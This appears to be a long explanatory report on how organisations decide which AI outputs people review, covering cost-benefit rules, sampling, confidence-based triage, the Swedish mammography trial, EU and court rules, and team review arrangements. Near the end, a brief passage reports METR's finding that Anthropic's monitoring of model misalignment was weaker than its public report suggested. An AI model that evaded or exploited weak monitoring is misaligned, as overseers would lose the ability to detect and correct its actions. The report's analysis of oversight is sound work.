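Much of a model's apparent preference for its own code may be a preference for a certain style. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku chose its own code over DeepSeek's 75% of the time, while Gemini and DeepSeek, judging the same pairs, chose Claude's about 64% of the time. Claude usually preferred whichever solution came with a written explanation, and its own usually did. Once the researchers removed differences in style, Claude showed no significant preference for its own code. A preference for style is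 still a problem for review, since an AI reviewer, like a human one, can favour code because it is neatly presented.

Author and reviewer can also make the same mistake because both lack the same information, and switching to a different model won't fix that. Srikanth gives the example of renaming a notification in OpenAI's software. The change looks like routine tidying and the program still compiles, but another OpenAI product listens for the old name and would stop receiving the messages. Nothing in the changed line shows this, so an engineer has to write it down. In OpenAI's tests, the AI reviewer found 58.3% of the problems it was required to find without such written rules and 98% with them, but the tests covered only rules that somebody had already thought to write.

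## Choosing which outputs a person reads

AI reviewers can comment on every output, but people rarely have time to read them all. An organisation can ask people to read everything, a random sample, the outputs where an error would do the most damage, or the ones its AI system marks as uncertain. Gan's capacity formula, given earlier, estimates how much people can check but does not identify which outputs they should choose.

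### When a review is worth its cost

A person should review an output when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the output contains an error, *d* is the chance that the reviewer catches it, *L* is the loss avoided by catching it, and *c* is the cost of the review. The left side is what the review saves on average. The table uses invented figures to apply the rule to two documents.

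| | Internal memo | Regulatory filing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error (*p*) | 10% | 3% |
| Chance that the reviewer catches it (*d*) | 80% | 80% |
| Loss avoided (*L*) | $300 | $500,000 |
| Cost of review (*c*) | $40 | $2,000 |
| Average saving (*p* × *d* × *L*) | $24 | $12,000 |
| Worth reviewing? | No | Yes |
| Chance of an error at which review breaks even | 16.7% | 0.5% |

The memo is more than three times as likely to contain an error, but reviewing it costs more than it saves. An organisation that assigned reviewers to wherever the AI makes the most mistakes would wrongly have them read the memo.

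*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) gives a similar rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements. A person should review an item when *c* + *r* × *L* is less than (1 − *q*) × *L*, where *q* is the chance that the software is right and *r* is the chance that the item is still wrong after review. This matches the rule above if reviewers never introduce errors into correct items. If they sometimes do, *r* rises and review is worth less, so Lonkar recommends recording how often this happens. The framework is theoretical and has no field data to support it.

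No single confidence threshold suits every document. If an AI system reports 95% confidence in both a memo and a filing, and that confidence is accurate, each has a 5% chance of containing an error, but only the filing needs a review because an error in it would do more harm.

The rule also helps to decide how thorough a review should be. A five-minute check of the memo's main figures might cost $7 and catch half of the errors. That would save $15 on average, so the check is worth doing even though a full review is not.

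A manager might consider a second reviewer for the filing. The chance that it contains an error is 3%, and the first reviewer has a 20% chance of missing it, so the chance that an error remains after one review is 0.6%. A second reviewer who catches 80% of the remaining errors saves $2,400 on average, which is more than the $2,000 cost. If the two reviewers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, the second catches only 40% of the remaining errors and saves $1,200 on average, which is less than the review costs.

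Reviewing an output delays other work. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team whose tasks wait in line for human attention. One factor in the average wait is *u*/(1 − *u*), where *u* is the share of the team's time already in use. The factor is 4 when the team is 80% busy and 19 when it is 95% busy, so an hour of review delays other work far more in a busy team. Reviewers who want to keep work moving read only the riskier drafts and spend less time on those. But the errors they miss can need correcting later, which takes up the same people's time.

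*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested whether an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, follows this kind of rule when it checks AI-written briefs. Its instructions set the loss at 3 minutes for each lookup and 10 hours for each missed error. Checking every line took nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so a full check was worthwhile if the stated error rate was above 4.5%. In almost every review, the reviewer checked either everything or nothing, and it switched between the two close to that break-even rate. However, the experimenters told the reviewer the error rate, and an organisation has to find out its own.

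### What a random sample can show

An organisation can estimate its error rate by having people check a random sample of outputs. If a share *p* of all outputs contain an error, the chance that a sample of *n* includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 2% of reports contain an error, a sample of 50 has a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of including at least one faulty report. A manager who reads 50 clean reports has therefore learned fairly little, because a process with that error rate would produce such a sample 36% of the time. The manager would need to read 149 reports to have a 95% chance of finding an error.

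| Share of outputs with an error | Chance that a sample of 50 includes one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 29 |
| 2% | 64% | 149 |
| 0.5% | 22% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 2,995 |

These figures hold only if the reviewer spots every error in the sample. If the reviewer catches only 80% of them, the chance of finding one among 50 reports at a 2% error rate falls to 55%, and the sample needed for a 95% chance rises to 186. The outputs also have to be independent of each other, and Lonkar points out that pages from one document or invoices from one supplier may not be. If the software misreads a supplier's layout, it may make the same mistake on all of that supplier's invoices, so a reviewer learns less from checking 149 of them than from checking 149 invoices from different suppliers.

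A sample without errors never shows that the error rate is zero. After *n* outputs without an error, the true rate could plausibly be as high as roughly 3/*n*, which is 6% after 50 outputs and 2% after 149. For the filing in the example, review is worthwhile unless the error rate is below 0.5%, so it would take 598 error-free filings to justify stopping. A firm that produces 20 filings a month would need two and a half years to collect them, and would probably have changed its AI model several times by then.

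Sampling estimates how often a process produces errors, but it doesn't catch the errors outside the sample. If 2% of 10,000 reports contain an error, a sample of 149 will include about three of the 200 faulty reports. The other 197 or so will go out unless the manager uses the results to fix the process or hold reports back. This may be acceptable for summaries of internal meetings, but knowing the error rate doesn't help a regulator who receives one of the faulty reports.

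### The four policies compared

Suppose a firm produces 980 memos and 20 filings a month, with the costs and error rates in the first table. A risk tier is a group of outputs that get the same level of review because an error in any of them would cost about the same. The memos therefore form one tier and the filings another. The next table compares the monthly costs of different review policies.

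| What people read | Cost of review | Expected loss from remaining errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $329,000 | $329,000 |
| Everything | $79,000 | $66,000 | $145,000 |
| A random tenth | $8,000 | $303,000 | $311,000 |
| All filings and no memos | $40,000 | $89,000 | $129,000 |
| The half the AI is least sure of, if its confidence is uninformative | $40,000 | $198,000 | $237,000 |
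| The half the AI is least sure of, if that half contains 90% of the errors | $40,000 | $92,000 | $132,000 |

(The figures are rounded, and the last two policies select half of the memos and half of the filings.)

Reading everything is much better than reading nothing, but reading the memos costs $39,000 and prevents only $24,000 of losses. Reading the memos might also make people worse at reviewing the filings, since they would have less time for each document.

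Reading the outputs that the AI marks as uncertain can work almost as well as reading by tier if the AI's confidence is lower when it is wrong. If its confidence is unrelated to its errors, the policy does far worse, because it amounts to reading a random half. An informative confidence signal is most useful when people combine it with tiers. If they read all the filings and the tenth of the memos with the lowest confidence, and that tenth contains half of the memos' errors, the total falls to about $122,000, the lowest of any policy considered here.

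Flagging can also give reviewers too much to check. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, notes that a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions raises 10,000 false alarms per million. If there were 1,000 real problems alongside those million harmless actions, at least ten of every eleven flags would be false. Reviewers who repeatedly dismiss false alarms may check later flags less carefully.

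### How much reading an AI system's confidence can save

*The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) measured how much work people could safely skip if they relied on an AI system's stated confidence. The study covered six tasks from financial services, such as extracting terms from fund documents, reconciling balances and summarising filings. Four AI models did each task three times in each of three setups, making 72 combinations of task, model and setup. In the first setup, the model only did the task. In the second, it also had to cite a source passage and state its confidence for each item. In the third, it did all of this and then checked its own output against the source.

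Ahuja calculated the review burden, the share of output a person must inspect to keep the remaining error rate below a set limit, here 1% of items. Ahuja assumed that reviewers would start with the items the AI was least sure of. Ahuja chose the cut-off on half of the cases and tested it on the other half, much as a firm would set one in a pilot and then apply it to new work.

| Setup | Review burden | Configurations in which the 1% limit held | Accuracy | Time per run |
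|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, with no stated confidence | 100% | 20 of 20 | 96.2% | 9.7 seconds |
| Citations and confidence | 49% | 17 of 20 | 94.8% | 11.9 seconds |
| Citations, confidence and self-verification | 44% | 16 of 20 | 94.8% | 22.1 seconds |

(The paper's abstract describes self-verification as the only setup that failed to hold the limit. By the paper's own counts, the limit also failed in three configurations with citations and confidence alone.)

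Asking the AI for citations and confidence roughly halved the amount that people had to read, even though the AI was no more accurate. But the cut-off for skipping human review let through too many errors in 3 of 20 configurations, so a firm that relied on it would need to keep checking a sample of the skipped items.

Self-verification appears to reduce reading further, but some of that reduction may come from reviewing too little. Knowing where the errors were, Ahuja calculated that people would have needed to review 47% of this setup's output, but they reviewed only 44% under the cut-off. The limit also failed one more time than it did without self-verification, a difference too small to mean much. The extra ten seconds of computing would matter little if self-verification really saved people time.

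The figure for the plain setup is 100% because reviewers had no basis for skipping any item without a stated confidence, so Ahuja counted all of them. In practice, a manager could still decide which items to skip based on the task. The AI models extracted fields from fund documents with 100% accuracy, so a random sample might be enough there, but they got about 20% of the reconciliation items wrong. Accuracy on reconciliation also varied by model. One of the four got only 32% of those items right, despite getting 93% right overall, so its average would have been a poor guide to how much to check.

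The confidence signal was weak. Ahuja measured how often a correct item had a higher stated confidence than an incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.63 with citations and confidence, below the 0.70 that Ahuja considers necessary for real use. On summaries of real filings it was 0.52, so reading the least confident parts of a summary would find hardly more errors than reading parts at random. Some of the overall saving may therefore come from easy tasks, where there were few errors to miss.

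Even with an error limit of 1% per item, a filing with 40 items could have about a one in three chance of containing at least one error, if errors are independent.

Ahuja was the study's only author, and four of the six tasks used synthetic documents, which are cleaner than real ones. One answer in the scoring key was wrong, so two models lost marks for correct answers. Every automated check had passed, and the mistake was noticed only because a result looked implausible. Ahuja calls the study a first measurement, and its exact percentages will not apply to other firms.

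### Matching readers to risk in breast screening

Researchers in Sweden have tested selection by risk on a much larger scale. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in the country's breast screening programme. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the MASAI trial, in which an AI system assigned each mammogram to one radiologist or two.

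Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual two readers without AI. In the AI group, the system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read the 7.2% that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and for higher-risk images they could display the system's marks on suspicious areas after looking for themselves.

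Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) later reported the cancers that screening had missed, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. Doctors diagnose these interval cancers after a clear result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The table's interval cancer counts come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

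| | AI score decides between one and two readers | Two readers for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists made 44% fewer readings in the AI group but found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The trial mainly tested whether interval cancers would be at most 20% more common with AI. The plausible range for their rate with AI ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the method passed, but the trial doesn't establish that the method reduces interval cancers.

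Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some grow too slowly to cause harm. Of the 76 additional cancers, 23 were non-invasive, meaning they had not yet spread into surrounding tissue. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade non-invasive cancers but acknowledged that some of the intermediate-grade ones might not have needed treatment.

The trial also can't separate the effect of choosing how many people read each image from the effect of the AI's marks. The risk score may have helped too, as Hernström and colleagues showed it to radiologists partly to make them more alert when cancer was more likely. The radiologists were instructed to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but they recalled only 39% of these women.

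At least one radiologist read every examination in MASAI. A Spanish trial, reported in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis for breast cancer screening* (2026), left low-risk examinations unread and compared this policy with ordinary double reading in the same 31,301 women. The AI policy reduced radiologists' workload by 64% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. But it increased the number of women recalled for further tests by 15%, and so did not meet the trial's standard for recalls.

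If no one reads the screening examinations that an AI system rates as low-risk, cancers that a radiologist would have found can be missed. In a German study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, the AI system labelled 59% of examinations in the AI group as normal, and radiologists found 20 cancers among them. Whether missing those cancers would be acceptable depends on how many others the radiologists could find in the time saved.

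These results transfer only partly to reports and filings. Screening programmes eventually learn most outcomes from biopsies and cancer registries, so they can measure how often a low score was wrong, but a consultancy may never discover that a study it cited does not exist. Mammograms are also uniform, and radiologists ask the same main question of each one, whereas a filing can have errors in its figures, legal reasoning or sources. The trial's 16 readers were specialists, and 11 of them read more than 5,000 examinations a year. Even within medicine, Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves breast cancer screening* cautions that MASAI covered one country, one AI system and one type of machine.

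The risk score also came from a system that had no part in making the image. An AI model that rates its own draft may assign high confidence to something it has misinterpreted, and even a separate model may miss some of the same errors, as in the code-review experiments described earlier.

### How selection fails

If an AI's confidence score is well calibrated, outputs scored at 99% are right 99% of the time. Suppose they are right only 95% of the time, and a document is worth reviewing whenever its chance of an error is above 2%. People who rely on the score would then skip documents they should read.

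Calibration can also fail after a successful test if the new cases differ from the old ones. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes an example from the UK's National Health Service. Google's mammography system had done well on 115,973 past mammograms, but when researchers ran it on live cases at 12 sites, the mix of cases had shifted and they needed to reset its threshold. A company that changes its AI model or takes on a new kind of client may need to reset its threshold too.

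A document can end up in the wrong tier when its author chooses the tier. The author usually knows the most about the document, but may also want to send it out today, and a low tier is the quickest way to do that. Even a small share of mislabelled documents can make it worth reading the whole tier. Suppose that 2 of every 1,000 supposed memos are really filings, and that a reader who opens one would notice and send it for a full review. Reading every memo would then save an average of about $44 per memo, up from $24, which is more than the $40 it costs to read one.

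Failures are hardest to see in a tier that nobody reads. If its error rate rises from 10% to 30%, nobody in the firm will find out, and the absence of reported errors will look like evidence that the tier is safe. The remedy is to have people check a random sample of the items that the policy would otherwise skip. The decision rule doesn't justify reading an extra memo, but it counts only the value of catching an error in that memo. A sample also shows whether the assumptions behind the tier still hold.

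*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates the review of payments in SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, and illustrates the value of reviewing some cases that the AI has not flagged. When the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions met their target for payment errors by relying on AI flags alone, compared with 25 when people also reviewed some unflagged cases. Making the AI flag every error it could detect did not help with the types of error it could not detect. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions about how well people and AI perform.

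Jarmak recommends checking both flagged and unflagged cases, with extra checks where the monitor is most likely to fail. The results then need to be weighted by each group's share of all outputs. Suppose 80 of the firm's 980 memos come from a new AI tool and 900 from an old one. A manager reads 40 of each and finds errors in eight from the new tool and two from the old. The simple average of the two error rates is 12.5%, but the estimated rate for all 980 memos is about 6%, because most come from the old tool.

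Regular checks also keep reviewers familiar with ordinary work. Jarmak warns that people who see only rare anomalies may lose the knowledge they need to recognise them, though the evidence comes from industrial plants.

A small random sample can show that a tier's error rate has tripled, but it is likely to miss a few mislabelled filings. If 2 in 1,000 memos are mislabelled filings, the firm would have to open about 1,500 memos for a 95% chance of finding one. Checking whether a document is in the right tier takes far less time than checking whether it is correct, so the manager could read 50 memos properly each month and, for the rest, look only at who will receive them.

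## Rules and working arrangements that make review consistent

Laws and professional rules sometimes determine which AI outputs an organisation must have people check. These rules usually make somebody responsible for the result, but they seldom specify how thorough the check must be or how several reviewers should share it. Organisations therefore need their own working arrangements, and researchers have tested few of these on AI output.

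### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's main oversight duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that these can include software that ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. An AI assistant that drafts consultancy reports would not normally count as high-risk.

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the company that develops a high-risk AI system must design it so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the Commission's *Article 26* page. This year's amendments did not change that duty, according to the copy of the article at artificialintelligenceact.eu.

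Article 26 leaves organisations free to arrange their own staff and resources, and it does not limit how many decisions one person may oversee. A bank could assign an employee 20 credit decisions a day or 2,000, though a regulator might argue that an employee with 2,000 lacks the "necessary support". IAPP reports that many teams point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough, but while a chart can identify the overseer, it does not show what that person examines or for how long.

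The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The reason given in recital 73, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, is that a wrong match can have significant consequences for the person identified. The recital allows one of the two to be the person operating the system.

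The article doesn't specify whether "separately" means that the second person can't see the first one's verdict. If they can see it, an officer could satisfy the rule by reading "match confirmed" and clicking the same button, which is the kind of primed check that nurses made in the hospital study. EU or national law can also waive the two-person rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

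None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The amendments also require the European Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26, which could eventually clarify how thorough human review must be.

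### What a lawyer's signature certifies

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure already requires lawyers in US federal courts to check their filings, whether or not they use AI. Anyone who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its facts and law. *Candor, Accuracy, and Responsibility in Court Filings* (2026), a set of guidelines from a magistrate judge in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Oklahoma, applies this duty equally to people who represent themselves. According to AEI, a think tank, a federal appeals court stressed in April 2026 that lawyers must verify their citations whatever tools they use.

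The duty becomes awkward when several people sign. The US District Court for the District of Kansas (2026), in *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc*, considered two briefs that contained invented quotations, one of which also cited a case that did not exist. Five lawyers had signed both:

- A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience drafted most of the text, using ChatGPT to find cases, and did not check them.
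- A junior lawyer from another firm added exhibit numbers and corrected typing errors, but had no instructions to question the senior lawyer's work.
- The local lawyer who filed the briefs read them in full, but checked no citations because none looked suspicious.
- The lead lawyer never looked at either brief.
- The fifth lawyer was working on a different document and was abroad on holiday when the briefs were filed.

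The court found that all five had broken Rule 11, because a signer can't delegate the duty to a colleague. It sanctioned four of them according to their roles. It released the junior lawyer from further sanctions because it concluded that superiors had put that lawyer in an "untenable position". The junior lawyer's firm banned AI, but the text came from a lawyer outside the firm.

The ruling makes it risky for a signer to assume that someone else has checked, but it doesn't settle how five signers should divide the work. If each of them spent two minutes on every citation in a brief with 40, the checking would take nearly seven hours in total, and the last few signers would probably find very little. The court condemned "blind reliance" on a colleague, which may leave room for relying on one who has recorded a proper check. It also pointed out that lawyers who haven't reviewed a document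 don't have to sign it. If those lawyers didn't sign, readers could put more trust in each signature.

The local lawyer's firm is instead developing a policy requiring its lawyers to independently check every citation in documents that other firms send them to file. This will duplicate work when the other firm has already checked the citations, but in this case it would have been the only check.

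In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association's ethics committee advised that managing lawyers must set clear policies on generative AI, and that supervisors must make reasonable efforts to see that staff follow them. The opinion is guidance, and each state sets its own binding rules. Under the opinion, the amount of checking needed depends on the tool and the task. For instance, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many contracts may not need to read them all if the tool was accurate on a smaller set that the lawyer checked by hand. The opinion does not specify the size of that smaller set. Even if 50 summaries were all correct, the error rate could still be about 6%, as the earlier sampling figures show.

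Courts are now also expecting opposing lawyers to check citations. A Minneapolis court called it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked an opponent's citations, which turned out to be fictional, but it did not sanction that lawyer, the ABA Journal reports. If this becomes a firm duty, a filing's author, its co-signers, the opposing lawyer and the judge could all end up checking the same cases. Opponents have a strong incentive to find faults, so their check is probably worth more than another co-signer's.

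Florida's Supreme Court replaced local courts' varied orders on disclosing and certifying AI use with one statewide rule, according to the National Law Review. Lawyers no longer have to learn each court's requirements, but they must still decide how to check their filings. Judges can impose sanctions when a filing contradicts what its signer certified.

### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

Companies also write their own rules after something goes wrong. More than 22,000 users reported problems during an outage of Amazon's shopping site in early March 2026, according to Fortune (2026). The Decoder, citing an internal email obtained by the *Financial Times*, reported that Amazon's junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's sign-off for every AI-assisted change.

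Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. The company also denied that AI-written code had caused any of the incidents. It said only one involved AI, when an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI agent had taken from an outdated internal wiki. In its own statement, Amazon blamed its systems for letting a user's error spread further than it should have. The *Financial Times* had seen an early version of a briefing that listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, and a later version without that reference.

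Internal documents also describe a temporary measure that depends less on who or what wrote the code. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports that the measure adds "controlled friction" to changes to about 335 systems that directly affect customers, including ordering and payments.

If Amazon's account is right, a rule that applied only to AI-written code would not have covered the incident, because a person made the mistake after reading bad advice. A rule for all "AI-assisted" changes might have covered it, but only if the engineer had thought to mention the advice. A rule based on the system at risk would have covered the change whether or not the engineer mentioned the advice, provided the system was on the rule's list.

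Senior sign-off also takes a lot of time. If six engineers each make two AI-assisted changes a day and a senior engineer spends 20 minutes reviewing each change, the senior engineer spends four hours a day on review.

After a separate incident, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, introduced "mandatory peer review for production access" (access to live systems). The Stack noted that AWS did not specify who counts as a peer.

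### AI policies in open-source projects

Volunteer software projects publish their rules, so researchers can count them. Hora and Robbes found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred projects on GitHub, according to *Who Pays the Review Cost?*. Of those policies, 78% permitted AI-assisted contributions, 51% required contributors to disclose them and 74% required human involvement.

Only about 87 of the 1,000 projects had a written requirement for human involvement. Others may apply the same review rules to every change or follow unwritten habits. "Human involvement" can also mean very different amounts of work. Some projects make the contributor responsible for understanding, validating and maintaining the code, which is much more demanding than only requiring a person to submit it.

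The same paper describes work by Chen and colleagues, who found that projects with explicit AI policies had more disclosure of AI use and richer discussion during review. This is a correlation, and maintainers who write a policy may also be the ones who review most actively. With a disclosure rule, reviewers at least learn that the contributor may not have written the code, which a polished description can hide.

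### Green's objection to human oversight

Requiring a person to oversee an AI system can also do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that most people can't do what such policies expect of them. They follow wrong advice and override good advice. He also argued that the policies still make flawed systems look acceptable. An agency can adopt a doubtful algorithm because a person is nominally in charge, then blame that person when the algorithm fails.

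Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then examine the justification and the evidence before the agency went ahead.

Some later writers share Green's doubts but think better design can make oversight effective. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Laux accepts that overseers are unreliable and proposes designing institutions to allow for their failures. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz, Baum and colleagues write that effective oversight requires overseers to have the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, control over their own conduct and intentions that fit the role. The junior lawyer in the Kansas case had access to the citations but little real power to challenge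 a senior colleague.

Green's first claim applies less to some kinds of review than to others. He wrote about government algorithms, some of which predict what a person will do, and an official often can't tell whether a prediction is right. A reviewer can find out whether a cited study exists by looking it up. The claim applies more strongly to a partner who must judge a long AI-written argument in ten minutes. It is also practical to gather the evidence Green demands, since the Swedish breast-screening trial tested a way of combining people and AI on more than 100,000 women.

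### Arrangements within a team

Most of the arrangements that organisations could adopt have a plausible mechanism and little direct evidence.

| Arrangement | What it is meant to prevent | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One named owner for each output | Everyone leaving the work to someone else | Tested in code review, but only for speed |
| A record of which properties each person checked | Assumed checks and duplicated review | Merely recommended |
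| A reviewer who did not write the prompt | The author's misunderstandings going unnoticed | Merely recommended |
| A second checker who can't see the first verdict | The second checker relying on the first | Tested only in other fields |
| Individual feedback, including planted errors | Reviewers making less effort in a group | Feedback tested only in other fields, planted errors merely recommended |
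| A limit on work entering the queue | Rushed or missing reviews | Merely recommended |
| Regular audits of finished reviews | Reviews that exist only on paper | Merely recommended |

#### An owner and a record

The first principle of Bara's framework for teams is that every AI output should have a named human owner. Without one, a team looking back at an error can't tell who was responsible, and people learn to avoid blame instead of learning from the mistake. The best evidence for naming a person is still Meta's trial, which measured speed but not errors.

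The owner makes sure that each property has a checker and holds the document back until the checks are complete, but doesn't have to do every check. Jarmak recommends giving people responsibility only where they have control. An owner who can't delay a document is in much the same position as Green's overseers. Each owner also needs a deputy, or work will stop when the owner is ill.

The record should state which property was checked, who checked it, and what they compared it with. "Opened all 40 sources and compared each with the sentence that cites it" shows the next reader what they can safely skip, whereas "Citations checked" could mean that someone looked at the formatting. A specific record also helps reviewers remember what they have checked. The lawyer who used ChatGPT in the Kansas case had meant to check the citations, and told the court that they might have thought they already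 had.

If such a record takes six minutes per report to complete, it saves time overall when it prevents at least one unnecessary 80-minute citation check in every 13 reports. People can fill it in without doing the check, but this is harder if they have to attach something that only the check produces, such as the printed cases that Judge Wingate now requires.

#### A separate reviewer and a blind one

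A reviewer who starts from the client's original request is more likely to notice if the person who wrote the prompt misunderstood that request. The UK government's *AQuA Book* requires someone other than the analyst to review analysis, but no study has compared how many errors get through with and without a separate reviewer of AI work.

A reviewer other than the author has to spend time learning the background, so a separate review is most useful for checking the reasoning and whether the output suits its purpose. It helps less with checking citations, because the author can open a source as easily as anyone else.

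When a property of an output is worth checking twice, hiding the first checker's verdict from the second should make the second check more useful. The evidence for this comes from simulated chemical plants, rail control and mammograms. Hiding the verdict also adds work, because the second checker can't skip what the first has settled and someone has to compare the two sets of findings afterwards.

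A team can keep a record of checks and still blind the second checker to the first one's findings, if the record shows straight away which properties someone has checked but hides the findings until after the second check. Likewise, a person can read the riskiest part of a change before opening an AI reviewer's comments, much as the Swedish radiologists looked at an image before displaying the AI's marks.

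#### Feedback and planted errors

In the laboratory, people who expected individual feedback worked about as hard in pairs as they did alone. Reviewers in offices rarely get this kind of feedback, because a missed error may not be discovered for months, and often never is. A manager can provide it by planting errors in drafts and telling each reviewer privately how many they found.

Airport security software similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags. Planted errors also make errors more common, which may help reviewers catch them, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. They would also give early warning if reviewers were losing their skill. Bara expects experienced staff to catch fewer AI errors as they do less of the work themselves, without anyone noticing the decline.

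A reviewer who finds 16 of 20 planted errors scores 80%, but their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. Scores may also overstate every reviewer's ability, because a wrong total is easier to plant than a subtle misreading of a study. The most serious risk is that a planted error reaches the client, so someone other than the reviewer should keep a list of the planted errors and confirm that all of them are gone before release.

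#### A limit on the queue

When more reports arrive than reviewers can check, a limit on the queue forces managers to decide openly whether to delay reports, hire more reviewers or give some reports a lighter review.

Without agreed arrangements for review, Bara writes, teams promise more work because AI drafts it quickly, then find that the time they saved has gone into a backlog of checking. Open-source maintainers face a similar problem when strangers send them AI-written changes. Afroz and colleagues, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, found that some projects have adopted measures to protect reviewers' time, and warned that these could make projects less open to newcomers.

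Inside a company, the main drawback of the limit is delay. Authors may also get around it by combining two reports into a longer one, so it is better to base the limit on expected review hours than on the number of documents.

### Checking the reviews themselves

Under any of these arrangements, reviewers can end up filling in the records without doing the checks, so organisations also need to audit their reviews. An auditor picks a few finished reports at random, repeats the checks listed in the record and counts what the reviewers missed. If each audit takes as long as the original review, auditing one report in 20 adds about 5% to review time.

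It is also worth testing whether a review can stop work, by submitting something that should fail and seeing what happens. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, where work can go ahead despite a recorded rejection, from an effective gate, where a rejection blocks the next step. Such a test might have revealed that staff at the two federal courts could put an unreviewed draft on the public record.

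Audits are easy to cut because they usually find little when things are going well. Bara describes a similar problem, the adoption paradox, in which careful oversight becomes harder to justify as AI becomes more capable, even though people then rely on the output more.

Many large companies assign responsibility for review through the three-lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors updated in 2020. In the first line, operating staff do the work and manage its risks. In the second, a risk or compliance function sets standards and challenges the operating staff. The third line is internal audit, which is independent of management. It examines whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board. If a company applied this model to AI output, the people who write and review reports would form the first line, the risk function would set the risk tiers and required checks,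 and internal audit would sample the results.

Widespread use of the three lines model is not evidence that it works. After the financial crisis, the UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards (2013) concluded in *Changing banking for good* that the three lines had given banks a false sense of security. It found that responsibilities were blurred and that staff in the second and third lines lacked the status to challenge those who brought in the money. Each line can also assume that another has examined the substance. To avoid this, internal audit has to open some of the cited sources itself instead of confirming that the risk function has a citation policy.

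An outside reviewer depends less on the organisation's goodwill. One example is the *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, published on 20 October. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their developers' intentions was low. METR's best guess was the same, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples withheld from the public version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If METR had reported only that it agreed, readers would not have learned of these reservations. Such a review requires the company to share confidential material with outsiders, who need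 enough expertise to judge it.

### The five-person report, revised

The consultancy from the warehouse example could apply most of these arrangements without hiring anyone. The consultant who wrote the prompt would own the report. Each person would sign only for the properties they had checked, and the partner couldn't release the report until every property had a name beside it.

| Property | Who checks it | Against what | Times checked before | Times checked now |
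|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | Consultant, then colleague | The firm's writing guide | 4 | 2 |
| Arithmetic | Finance specialist | The supermarket's cost data | 1 | 1 |
| Facts and citations | Consultant checks all 40 sources, then colleague checks 10 | The sources themselves | 0 | 1, and 2 for a quarter of the sources |
| Reasoning | Partner in charge | The evidence that survives the citation check | 0 | 1 |
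| Fitness for purpose | Client's project manager, after asking both warehouse managers | The original question and what each site stores | 0 | 1 |
| Confidentiality | Partner in charge | The contract | 0 | 1 |
| **Sign-offs** | | | **5** | **5** |

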